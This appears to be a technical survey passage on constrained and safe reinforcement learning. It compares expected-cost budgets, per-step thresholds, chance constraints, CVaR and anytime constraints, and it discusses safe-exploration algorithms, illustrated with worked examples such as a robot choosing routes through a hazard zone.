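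### Can per-step thresholds replace a budget?

Wachi and colleagues claim that any expected-cost budget can be transformed into thresholds on the expected cost of each step. By their definition, the thresholds must allow exactly the same policies as the budget.

Their argument tracks the remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $\eta_0 = d$ and changes by

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

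Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for later costs counting less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 5, a first step that costs 0.5 leaves a budget of $4.5/0.9 = 5$, the same as before. Because costs are never negative, a trajectory stays within budget exactly when each step costs no more than $\eta_t$. The survey takes the expectation of both sides of this inequality and sets the threshold for each step to $\xi_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$.

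The algebra is correct, but these thresholds depend on the policy $\pi$. To see why this matters, take a task with two steps and no discounting. At each step, the agent chooses between a cautious action that costs 0 and a risky one that costs 1. It takes the risk with probability $p_1$ at the first step and $p_2$ at the second. A budget of 1 on the expected total requires

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1 .$$

On a plot of $p_1$ against $p_2$, the policies within budget form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Fixed thresholds require $p_1 \le \xi_1$ and $p_2 \le \xi_2$, which gives a rectangle. A rectangle that contains both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ also contains $(1,1)$, where the agent takes both risks and exceeds the budget with a total of 2. So no fixed thresholds allow exactly the same policies as the budget. The survey's thresholds, $\xi_1 = 1$ and $\xi_2 = 1 - p_1$, reproduce the triangle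 only because the second depends on $p_1$, which restates the budget in different notation.

Fixed thresholds guarantee that the agent stays within the budget only if $\xi_1 + \xi_2 \le 1$, and the rectangle they define then covers at most half the triangle's area. Suppose the risky action earns 3 at the first step and 5 at the second, while the cautious one earns nothing. Under the trajectory budget, the agent does best to take only the second risk, for a reward of 5. If the designer splits the budget evenly between the steps, the agent takes each risk half the time and earns 4. Thresholds of 0 and 1 would allow the full reward of 5, but the designer would have to know in advance which risk was worth taking. In longer tasks too, setting each threshold to the optimal policy's expected cost at that step keeps the policy optimal, but finding those thresholds requires solving the original problem.

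The reduction does hold if the budget applies to every trajectory with probability one. The threshold at each step is then the budget remaining on that trajectory, which the agent can calculate from the costs so far. In the two-step task, suppose the agent takes each risk half the time. If it decides independently at each step, a quarter of its trajectories cost 2. If it takes the second risk only when it skipped the first, every trajectory costs 1. This requires the agent to keep track of its costs, for instance by including the remaining budget in its state.

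An agent that checks each step against its remaining budget can still get stuck. For example, it might enter a corridor with 1 unit left when both ways out use 2. Every earlier step stayed within the budget, but no permitted action remains, so the agent also has to plan ahead. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls the possible lack of a safe action the biggest difficulty with its formulation.

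*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more cautious threshold, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. When the policy proposes an action whose cost exceeds the threshold, the controller changes the action. The simplest such rule would divide the remaining budget by the number of steps left. In the 1,000-step task, this threshold starts at 0.025. Even if the robot incurs no cost, the threshold reaches 1 only when 25 steps remain, so the robot has to delay its hazard crossing until then.

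### When the budget is zero

The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the budget is zero. A trajectory's total cost can't be negative, so if the average total is zero, the total is zero with probability one. In the two-step task, the triangle shrinks to the point $(0,0)$, which is also the only point that fixed thresholds of zero allow. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to write the requirement "never enter an unsafe state" as an ordinary CMDP, so that standard algorithms for constrained policies apply.

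The same method can enforce a positive per-step limit $\xi$ by replacing the cost $c$ with its excess over the limit, $\max(c - \xi, 0)$, and setting the budget for the excess to zero. The cost then never exceeds $\xi$ at any step. The budget has to be exactly zero, because even an expected total excess of 0.001 allows one trajectory in 50,000 to have a total excess of 50.

A zero budget also leaves no safety margin, because a policy's cost can't be less than zero. Learning algorithms that need a margin to explore therefore don't apply. Wagner and colleagues avoid this problem by seeking safety only in the final policy, and they assume that training happens in simulation or a controlled environment. They defend the zero budget by arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and that a positive threshold adds another setting to tune.

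### Growing a certified safe set

Per-step limits make exploration easier in one respect, because the agent can judge the next step without estimating the cost of a whole trajectory. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms that guarantee safety during training typically use per-step limits, while algorithms for trajectory budgets usually aim for safety after convergence. Exceptions include DOPE, which keeps the expected cost within budget throughout training.

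Many per-step methods start from a small set of states that the designers know to be safe and rely on smoothness to expand it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies this idea to a grid. A cell $s$ is safe if its safety value $g(s)$ is at least $h$. The agent can predict where each move leads, but it has only noisy measurements of $g$ from the cells it visits. It is also given a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that $g$ can change per unit of distance.

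Suppose the measurements show with high confidence that $g(s')$ is at least $l(s')$. The agent can then certify another cell $s$ if

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h .$$

In the experiments, $L$ is 0.08, so if a cell's lower bound is 0.2 above the threshold, the agent can certify cells up to 2.5 units away. It adds a cell to its safe set only if it can also reach the cell and return by a safe path. Otherwise a rover might drive into a pit with a flat, safe floor and be unable to get out.

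The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, finds cells on the edge of the safe set from which the set might still grow. It sends the agent to the most uncertain of these, updates its estimates and repeats. Once the uncertainty is small everywhere in the set, it switches to maximising reward there. If the assumptions hold, the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe cell is at most $\delta$, which is 0.05 in the experiments.

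Murali and colleagues tested CoLSAFE-MDP on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, using elevation data from an orbiting camera. They counted cells with slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, which made up about a sixth of the grid. They compared it with SNO-MDP, an older algorithm that estimates safety with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

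| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

The 1,979 in the first row is puzzling. It can't be a count of distinct safe cells, because a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which roughly 1,330 are safe. SNO-MDP's count is smaller partly because the version in the comparison is designed to stop expanding its safe set early, once the best policy it can find heads back into the set. The two algorithms differ by only one violation on one piece of terrain, which is weak evidence that either is safer. The difference in speed is more convincing, since it also appeared on synthetic grids. However, CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements, because it expands its safe set more conservatively.

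Every method of this type depends on some form of continuity. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves this for an agent with an uncertain model of its environment. The agent may only take actions after which it can stay safe forever, whichever outcome in its model turns out to be real. These actions make up its feasible zone. To enlarge the zone, the agent has to rule out some possible outcomes of actions outside it, but it can only collect data inside. It therefore needs continuity to infer anything about actions outside the zone from that data.

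Designers have a strong reason to assume a high Lipschitz constant, because an assumed constant below the true one would invalidate the safety proof. But even a slightly high value can prevent almost all exploration. In one test by Yang and colleagues, an object moves along a line and the agent adjusts its velocity, keeping both position and velocity within bounds. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. When they assumed 1.73 or 1.90, the agent eventually explored all of the largest zone that any method could reach. When they assumed 2.00, which is 16% too high, it explored 1.08% of that zone and stopped.

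Other methods modify the agent's actions directly. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on ATACOM, a safety layer between a robot's learning policy and its motors. Near a constraint boundary, the original ATACOM scaled down movement both toward and away from the boundary, but not along it, which made it hard for the robot to leave. The new version intervenes only when the action would bring the robot closer. The robot can explore from the first step, but the safety guarantee assumes a perfect model of both the dynamics and the constraints.

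### Learning without a known safe action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) presents SUCBVI, an algorithm that needs no safe starting policy. Unlike safe-set methods, which treat an untested state as dangerous until the data show otherwise, SUCBVI treats every action as safe until it has evidence to the contrary. It will therefore take some unsafe actions, and is designed to limit their total.

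In their setting, each state has an unknown cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total violation is

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \max\big(c(s_t^k) - \tau,\ 0\big),$$

where $s_t^k$ is the state at step $t$ of episode $k$. A safe step adds nothing and can't cancel an unsafe one. For example, suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and four steps cost 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their total of 1 is well within a budget of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, but the step-wise violation is 0.5.

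The agent also has to avoid states that are safe in themselves but lead to trouble, such as driving towards a wall too fast to stop. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states, the algorithm finds these by working backwards from $\mathcal{U}_H = \mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{U}_t = \mathcal{U}_{t+1} \cup \{s : \text{every action in } s \text{ might lead to } \mathcal{U}_{t+1}\}.$$

An action is safe at step $t$ if it can't lead to a state in $\mathcal{U}_{t+1}$. At first, the algorithm has no record of where any action leads, so every action appears safe. It marks a state as unsafe only when even a low estimate of its cost exceeds $\tau$. Before each episode, it recomputes these sets from the data so far and plans for the highest plausible reward, using only actions that still appear safe. Afterwards, it records any new outcomes.

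With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T = KH$ steps in total, Xiong and colleagues prove that with high probability the violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from noisy cost measurements. It grows more slowly than $T$, so the average violation per step tends to zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, this term stops growing with $T$, again apart from logarithms. The second term comes from surprises. An action can lead somewhere new at most $S^2AH$ times, and each surprise can spoil at most one episode of $H$ steps. The regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best policy that never enters an unsafe state, is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

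They also prove that an algorithm that keeps its regret reasonably low in every environment must incur a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in at least one, so the first term is close to the best possible without prior knowledge. The second term can be very large. In their test grid, which has 25 states and 4 actions, $S^2A$ is 2,500. A violation can't exceed 1 per step, and the bound is no tighter than that until the agent has completed more than $2{,}500H$ episodes. Their experiment ran for 20,000 episodes, which is too few if an episode has 8 steps or more. A move in a grid can only lead to a few cells, though, so there would be far fewer surprises than the bound allows for.

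In the experiment, SUCBVI approached the highest reward available to a policy that never enters an unsafe state. Three algorithms for expected-cost budgets approached the optimum for their constraint, which allows occasional visits to unsafe states. Because the budget algorithms were solving a different problem, the comparison mostly reflects the difference between the constraints.

### Which limit suits which harm

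A trajectory budget suits limited resources as well as accumulating harms. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. A per-step limit would work poorly here because many steps that each use little power can together drain the battery.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where one violation would be catastrophic, with examples including collisions in autonomous driving, the orientation of aircraft and spacecraft, and voltage in power systems. It considers softer constraints adequate for preferences and for errors that the system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. Hard limits require an accurate model and make the agent more conservative. The review suggests using soft penalties during training and a hard filter on actions once the system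 is in use. This is reasonable if the agent trains in a simulator, but it offers little protection if the agent trains in the real world.

Some systems need both a trajectory budget and a limit on every step. Medicines often come with a maximum single dose and a maximum daily dose, since a patient can exceed either one without exceeding the other. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a hard constraint against collisions with a cumulative limit on energy. It enforces the collision constraint with a growing penalty and the energy limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Both guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't rule out collisions early in training.

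Adding a per-step limit to a budget does not always reduce the reward. At the fork, with a budget of 1, the robot's best policy never uses the fast route, so it loses no reward if the designer also caps each step at 2. With a budget of 3, the best policy takes the fast route half the time and the slow route otherwise, for an average reward of 9.5. The cap rules out the fast route and reduces the reward to 9.

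## What does a bound on expected cost say about a single trajectory?

An expected-cost budget lets low-cost trajectories offset high-cost ones. At the fork from the earlier sections, the robot's best policy under a budget of 1 takes the zero-cost detour half the time and goes slowly through the hazard zone the other half, at a cost of 2, twice the budget.

### How much an average rules out

An average does limit how common very expensive trajectories can be. Write $C$ for the total cost of a trajectory. Trajectories that cost at least $kd$ add at least $kd \cdot \Pr(C \ge kd)$ to the average, and the others add at least zero. If the average is at most $d$, then

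$$\Pr(C \ge kd) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

With a budget of 5 expected collisions, for example, Markov's inequality implies that at most one trajectory in ten can have 50 or more. But the inequality is almost useless for trajectories that slightly exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and each trajectory has a cost of 26 with probability $25/26$ and zero otherwise. The average cost is 25, yet about 96% of trajectories are over budget.

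A trained agent's worst episodes can far exceed its cost budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, running each final policy for 100 episodes. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on average. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so high costs in their worst episodes are unsurprising. The exception was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm for expected-cost budgets, on one task. Its average cost was 19, within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

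### Constraints on the whole distribution

A chance constraint limits how often a trajectory may exceed its budget:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > d) \le \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, at most one trajectory in ten may cost more than $d$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) applies this constraint to discounted costs and recommends it for reliability requirements in areas such as energy and transport. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes it as most useful where there is a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The constraint doesn't account for how far a trajectory's cost exceeds $d$.

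Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take this into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, and the constraint caps it at $d$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu} \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C - \nu,\ 0)\big] \Big\} \le d .$$

Raising $\nu$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times $\Pr(C > \nu)/\alpha$. For a continuous cost distribution, these changes cancel when exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories cost more than $\nu$. The best $\nu$ is therefore the cutoff where the tail begins, and the formula gives the tail's average cost because it adds the tail's average excess over the cutoff to the cutoff itself. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible cost.

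An almost-sure constraint applies the budget to every trajectory, with probability one:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \le d) = 1 .$$

An anytime constraint applies it to the running total at every moment:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t} c(s_i,a_i) \le d \ \text{ for every } t\Big) = 1 .$$

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a limit on the final total is the same as a limit on the running total. The two limits differ if the agent can recover some of its budget. For example, a robot that uses 3 units of charge and then recharges 2 has a final total of 1, but its running total reached 3.

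The anytime constraint implies all the others, and the almost-sure constraint implies the remaining three. A CVaR cap of $d$ implies an expected cost of at most $d$, since the average cost of the worst trajectories is at least the average over all of them. It also implies a chance constraint with $\delta = \alpha$, because if a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the trajectories exceeded $d$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ would exceed it too. A chance constraint does not imply the expected-cost constraint. If a tenth of trajectories cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, a 10% chance constraint with a budget of 1 holds, but the expected cost is 100.

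### The hazard zone under each constraint

At the fork, the detour earns a reward of 6, the slow route through the zone earns 9 at a cost of 2, and the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4. Both routes through the zone exceed a budget of 1, so under a 10% chance constraint the robot can enter the zone on at most a tenth of its trajectories. On those it takes the fast route, which earns the most, for an average reward of $6 + 0.1 \times 4 = 6.4$. The constraint limits how often the robot exceeds the budget but not by how much, so the robot would make the same choice if the fast route cost 400.

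Now suppose the designer caps CVaR over the worst 10% of trajectories at 1. If the robot entered the zone on at least 10% of its trajectories, every trajectory in the worst 10% would cost at least 2, which would violate the cap. The robot must therefore enter on fewer than 10%, and all its costly trajectories fall within the worst 10%. CVaR is then ten times the expected cost, so the cap limits expected cost to 0.1. The slow route gives more reward per unit of cost, and the robot takes it on 5% of its trajectories, for an average reward of 6.15.

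| Constraint, with a budget of 1 | Best policy | Average reward | Average cost | Trajectories over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Slow route 50% of the time | 7.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% chance constraint | Fast route 10% of the time | 6.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | Slow route 5% of the time | 6.15 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Almost-sure or anytime | Detour every time | 6 | 0 | 0% |

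The order of these rewards depends on the budget. With a budget of 2, the robot can go slowly every time under any of the constraints and earn a reward of 9. Only the chance constraint lets it earn more, because it allows the robot to go fast on a tenth of its trajectories. That raises the average reward to 9.1 and the average cost to 2.2, which would violate the expected-cost constraint.

### From expected unsafe steps to the chance of any

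For some tasks, a single unsafe step is a failure. Wachi and colleagues describe a joint chance constraint for this case, which limits the probability that the agent ever enters a set $\mathcal{U}$ of unsafe states. They consider it very hard to enforce directly, so most work approximates it or makes extra assumptions. One approximation uses an ordinary expected-cost budget. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory. Then

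$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in \mathcal{U}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The first step of the derivation holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the second, let each time step have a variable that is 1 if the time step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each variable's expectation is the probability that its time step is unsafe, and the variables add up to $N$.

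A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of failure can therefore assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, set the expected-cost budget to 0.01, and still use the linear program for occupancy measures. A budget of 1 or more doesn't limit the chance of failure, since every probability is at most 1.

The bound is tight if a trajectory never has more than one unsafe step, but loose if unsafe steps come in clusters. The hazard from the previous section takes 25 steps to cross. A robot that crosses it on one trajectory in 100 averages 0.25 unsafe steps per trajectory, so the bound allows for a failure probability of up to 25%, although the true probability is 1%. To meet a budget of 0.01, the robot could cross the hazard on only one trajectory in 2,500.

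### Same visits, different risks

The bound is loose because visit frequencies don't record which unsafe steps belong to the same trajectory. The two-step task from the previous section, in which each risk costs 1 and the budget is 1, isolates the problem. Three policies take the risky action with probability $1/2$ at each step:

| Policy | Expected cost | Trajectories over budget | Average cost of the worst half |
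|---|---|---|---|
| Take one risk, at a random step | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Flip a coin at each step | 1 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Flip one coin and take both risks or neither | 1 | 50% | 2 |

The first and third policies have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, so no constraint on the occupancy measure of the ordinary states, linear or otherwise, can allow the first and forbid the third.

Recovering a policy from the measure is also unsafe. Dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state gives a policy that flips a coin at each step. The first policy never exceeds the budget, but the policy recovered from its measure exceeds it on a quarter of trajectories. The two policies have the same expected reward and cost, which is all that the earlier argument for stationary policies established. At the fork, visit frequencies were enough to calculate the risk only because the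 robot incurs a cost at most once per trajectory.

Lu and Yi note that chance constraints also lack the convexity that makes linear programming possible. In the two-step task, an agent that takes the two risks independently, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, exceeds the budget with probability $p_1 p_2$. The policies $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ both exceed it on 10% of trajectories, but the policy halfway between them, $(0.55, 0.55)$, exceeds it on about 30%. To distinguish the policies in the table, the designer must add the cost so far, or the remaining budget, to the state.

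### Training an agent to limit its worst trajectories

Chow and colleagues optimise a CVaR constraint by treating the cutoff $\nu$ as something else to learn. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a multiplier $\lambda$, their Lagrangian, rewritten here for rewards, is

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[R] - \lambda\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,\ 0)\big] - d\Big),$$

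where $R$ is the return of a trajectory. The algorithm runs a batch of trajectories with the current policy and then makes three updates:

1. It raises $\nu$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the trajectories cost more than $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do.
2. It changes $\theta$ to make high-return trajectories more likely and those that cost more than $\nu$ less likely, in proportion to the excess.
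3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $d$, and lowers it otherwise.

The cutoff changes fastest and the multiplier slowest, so each update can treat the slower quantities as nearly fixed. Under standard assumptions about step sizes and smoothness, Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum with probability one. This guarantee applies only in the limit, so the policies the agent runs during training may break the constraint. The method also needs a lot of data, because only trajectories in the tail, about one in 20 when $\alpha = 0.05$, carry information about the excess.

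They tested the method on a buyer who must purchase a good within 20 steps. The price doubles with probability 0.65 at each step and halves otherwise, and waiting adds a small charge. The CVaR constraint requires the worst 5% of outcomes to cost at most 3 on average, while the chance constraint allows at most 5% of outcomes to reach 3. They also tried actor-critic versions, which learn estimates of future cost and can update the policy after every step.

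| Algorithm | Constraint | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | Chance | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | Chance | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The CVaR policies stay below their limit with some slack, and the policy-gradient version has an average cost 70% higher than it would without a constraint. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and suggest mixing the constrained policy with the unconstrained one to use up the slack. The actor-critic with a chance constraint behaves like the robot that chose the fast route. Its 95th-percentile cost is 2.3, well below the limit, but its worst 5% of outcomes cost more than those of the unconstrained actor-critic.

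In a second test, the algorithm chose which advertisements to show to simulated website visitors. The CVaR constraint required the worst 5% of visitors to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks. The policy-gradient and actor-critic versions both met this constraint, but average clicks fell by 28% and 56%, respectively.

Later methods estimate the tail with neural networks. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, whose safety critic estimates the distribution of future cost from each state and action instead of only its mean. In the simplest version, the critic learns a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$ and assumes a Gaussian distribution, which gives

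$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the multiplier on cost.

The Gaussian assumption can badly underestimate rare, severe harm. Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives about 63, while the worst tenth averages 100. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues add a version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution. They report that both versions behave safely when costs are roughly Gaussian,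 and that the quantile version controls risk better otherwise.

Both versions depend on the critic to set the penalty. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the agent violates the constraint. One alternative is to adjust the multiplier using the actual costs of recent episodes. The critic estimates discounted cost from the current state onward, so even an accurate estimate can differ from the CVaR of a whole episode's undiscounted cost.

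Tetteh and Fleming measured whole episodes and found that WCSAC kept the worst tenth within budget on two of four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots have to move without exceeding a speed limit. Ordinary Lagrangian methods also did this on some locomotion tasks when trained with a lower expected-cost budget, although only in single runs. This fits the fork example, where a CVaR cap of 1 had the same effect as an expected-cost budget of 0.1.

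On navigation tasks with many hazards, nothing they tried controlled the tail. With stronger penalties, the return fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs more than five times the budget. They suggest that the tail is controllable only when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. But a robot that stayed where it started would presumably incur little cost, so the remaining cost is probably due at least partly to a failure of training. We also can't tell from their experiments whether the cost pattern or some other difference between locomotion and navigation explains the results.

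### Limiting expected cost after every history

Even with CVaR, the designer assesses the policy from the start of the task. A robot might later reach a crowded room where its expected future harm is unacceptable, although its policy looked safe at the outset. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a model that applies a limit again at every point. After any history $h = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ that the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most a threshold for the current state:

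$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} c(s_k,a_k) \,\Big|\, h\Big] \le \theta(s_t).$$

If the threshold of 1 applied in every state, the robot at the fork could never enter the hazard zone, because once inside it would face a cost of at least 2. Low-cost trajectories elsewhere could no longer offset that cost.

But the constraint still limits an expectation. A final action with a 1% chance of costing 50 has an expected cost of 0.5, so a threshold of 1 permits it. Past costs don't count toward it either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step always has an expected discounted future cost of 1, however much it has already incurred. Gan and Mandal note that anytime constraints instead limit the cost accumulated so far.

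In an ordinary discounted CMDP, some stationary policy is always optimal. Gan and Mandal use a three-state example to show that this can fail when each state has its own cost threshold. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, then moves to $s_3$. There it chooses action $a$, with no reward or cost, or action $b$, with a reward and cost of 1 each, and the task ends. The threshold is 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for the other two states.

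A stationary policy has the same action probabilities in $s_3$ whether the agent started in $s_1$ or $s_2$. If it chooses $b$ with any positive probability, the expected future cost at $s_1$ exceeds the threshold of 0, so it must always choose $a$ and earn nothing. A policy that also depends on the starting state can choose $a$ after $s_1$ and $b$ after $s_2$. It satisfies every threshold and earns $\gamma/2$ on average, because it receives the reward half the time, discounted by one step.

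#### Why stationary policies are hard to optimise

Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, so a designer who accepts the lower reward in return for a simpler policy has no polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best one unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard for some fixed tolerances that let the policy earn slightly less than the best reward and slightly exceed the thresholds.

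Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_4$ is false". It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable lists from lists in which no assignment satisfies more than a certain fraction of the clauses.

In the decision problem, the agent starts at a random clause, picks one of its three conditions, and moves to a state for the variable in that condition, where it declares the variable true or false. The rewards, costs and thresholds allow it to collect the full reward only if the declaration agrees with the condition. A stationary policy must make the same declaration about $x_1$ whichever clause led there, so collecting the full reward every time requires one assignment that satisfies every clause. An agent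 with memory can declare whatever value suits the condition it just picked, even if no such assignment exists.

#### A polynomial-time algorithm with memory

Memory therefore makes the problem easier, although the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Gan and Mandal use a method called value-set iteration to avoid listing every history. For each state, it calculates the set of all (expected reward, expected cost) pairs that a policy can achieve from there while respecting every threshold.

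The algorithm starts with sets that are certainly too large. It keeps a pair for state $s$ only if the pair's cost is at most $\theta(s)$ and the agent can produce the pair by choosing an action distribution now and one pair from each possible next state's current set. Repeating this test shrinks the sets until they contain only achievable pairs.

In the three-state example, the set for $s_3$ contains every pair $(p,p)$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, where $p$ is the probability of choosing $b$. Only $(0,0)$ remains in the set for $s_1$, while the set for $s_2$ includes $(\gamma,\gamma)$. The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the set for its starting state. When it reaches $s_3$, its target is $(0,0)$ if it came from $s_1$, so it chooses $a$, and $(1,1)$ if it came from $s_2$, so it chooses $b$. The agent only has to remember the two numbers in its target, not the rest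 of its history.

To guarantee that the calculation finishes, the algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid with spacing

$$\xi = (1-\gamma)\min\{\epsilon,\ \delta/2\}.$$

Every round except the last removes at least one grid point, and a linear program can check each point. The resulting policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward and exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

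This can still be a very long time. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and both tolerances at 0.1, the grid spacing is 0.0005, and each state has about 160 billion grid points. Each additional cost function adds a dimension to the grid. Gan and Mandal's code uses integer programming to search for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. Their demonstration has only four states and five actions. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, so an agent can't yet use it to explore an unknown environment.

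## What changes when the agent tracks its remaining budget?

A policy that depends only on the current state has to act the same way whether the trajectory has used none of its budget or nearly all of it. If the state also includes the remaining budget, the policy can take more risks when plenty is left and fewer as it runs low. Ordinary learning algorithms can then handle almost-sure and chance constraints, although the enlarged problem can be much harder to solve.

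### A running account

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, start from the budget left after step $t$:

$$w_t = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t} \gamma^m c(s_m,a_m).$$

To update $w_t$, the agent would need to know the time, because a cost at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one at the start. They therefore track $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma^t$, which measures the remaining budget in terms of what a cost counts at step $t$. It starts at $z_0 = d$, and its update no longer depends on the time:

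$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The rule is the same as for the per-step thresholds discussed earlier, but the policy also takes $z$ as an input. Suppose the budget is 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and every step costs 1. Then $z$ goes from 2 to 1.11, 0.12 and −0.97. It turns negative after the third cost, which raises the discounted total from 1.9 to 2.71, past the budget.

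As before, a trajectory stays within budget exactly when $z$ never falls below zero. The next value of $z$ depends only on the current state, action and $z$, so the pair $(s,z)$ can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Sauté RL then removes the constraint and changes the reward. Written for rewards instead of the paper's task costs, the new reward is

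$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

If exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, any policy with a nonzero chance of exceeding it has an expected return of minus infinity. So if an optimal policy has a finite expected return, it stays within the budget with probability one and has the highest expected return of all policies that do.

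Practical algorithms need a finite $n$. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also rely on the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that may follow it. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity assumptions, this equation holds for finite $n$, so some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. They also prove that the optimal value converges to the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows. But neither result guarantees that the best policy for a particular $n$ is safe.

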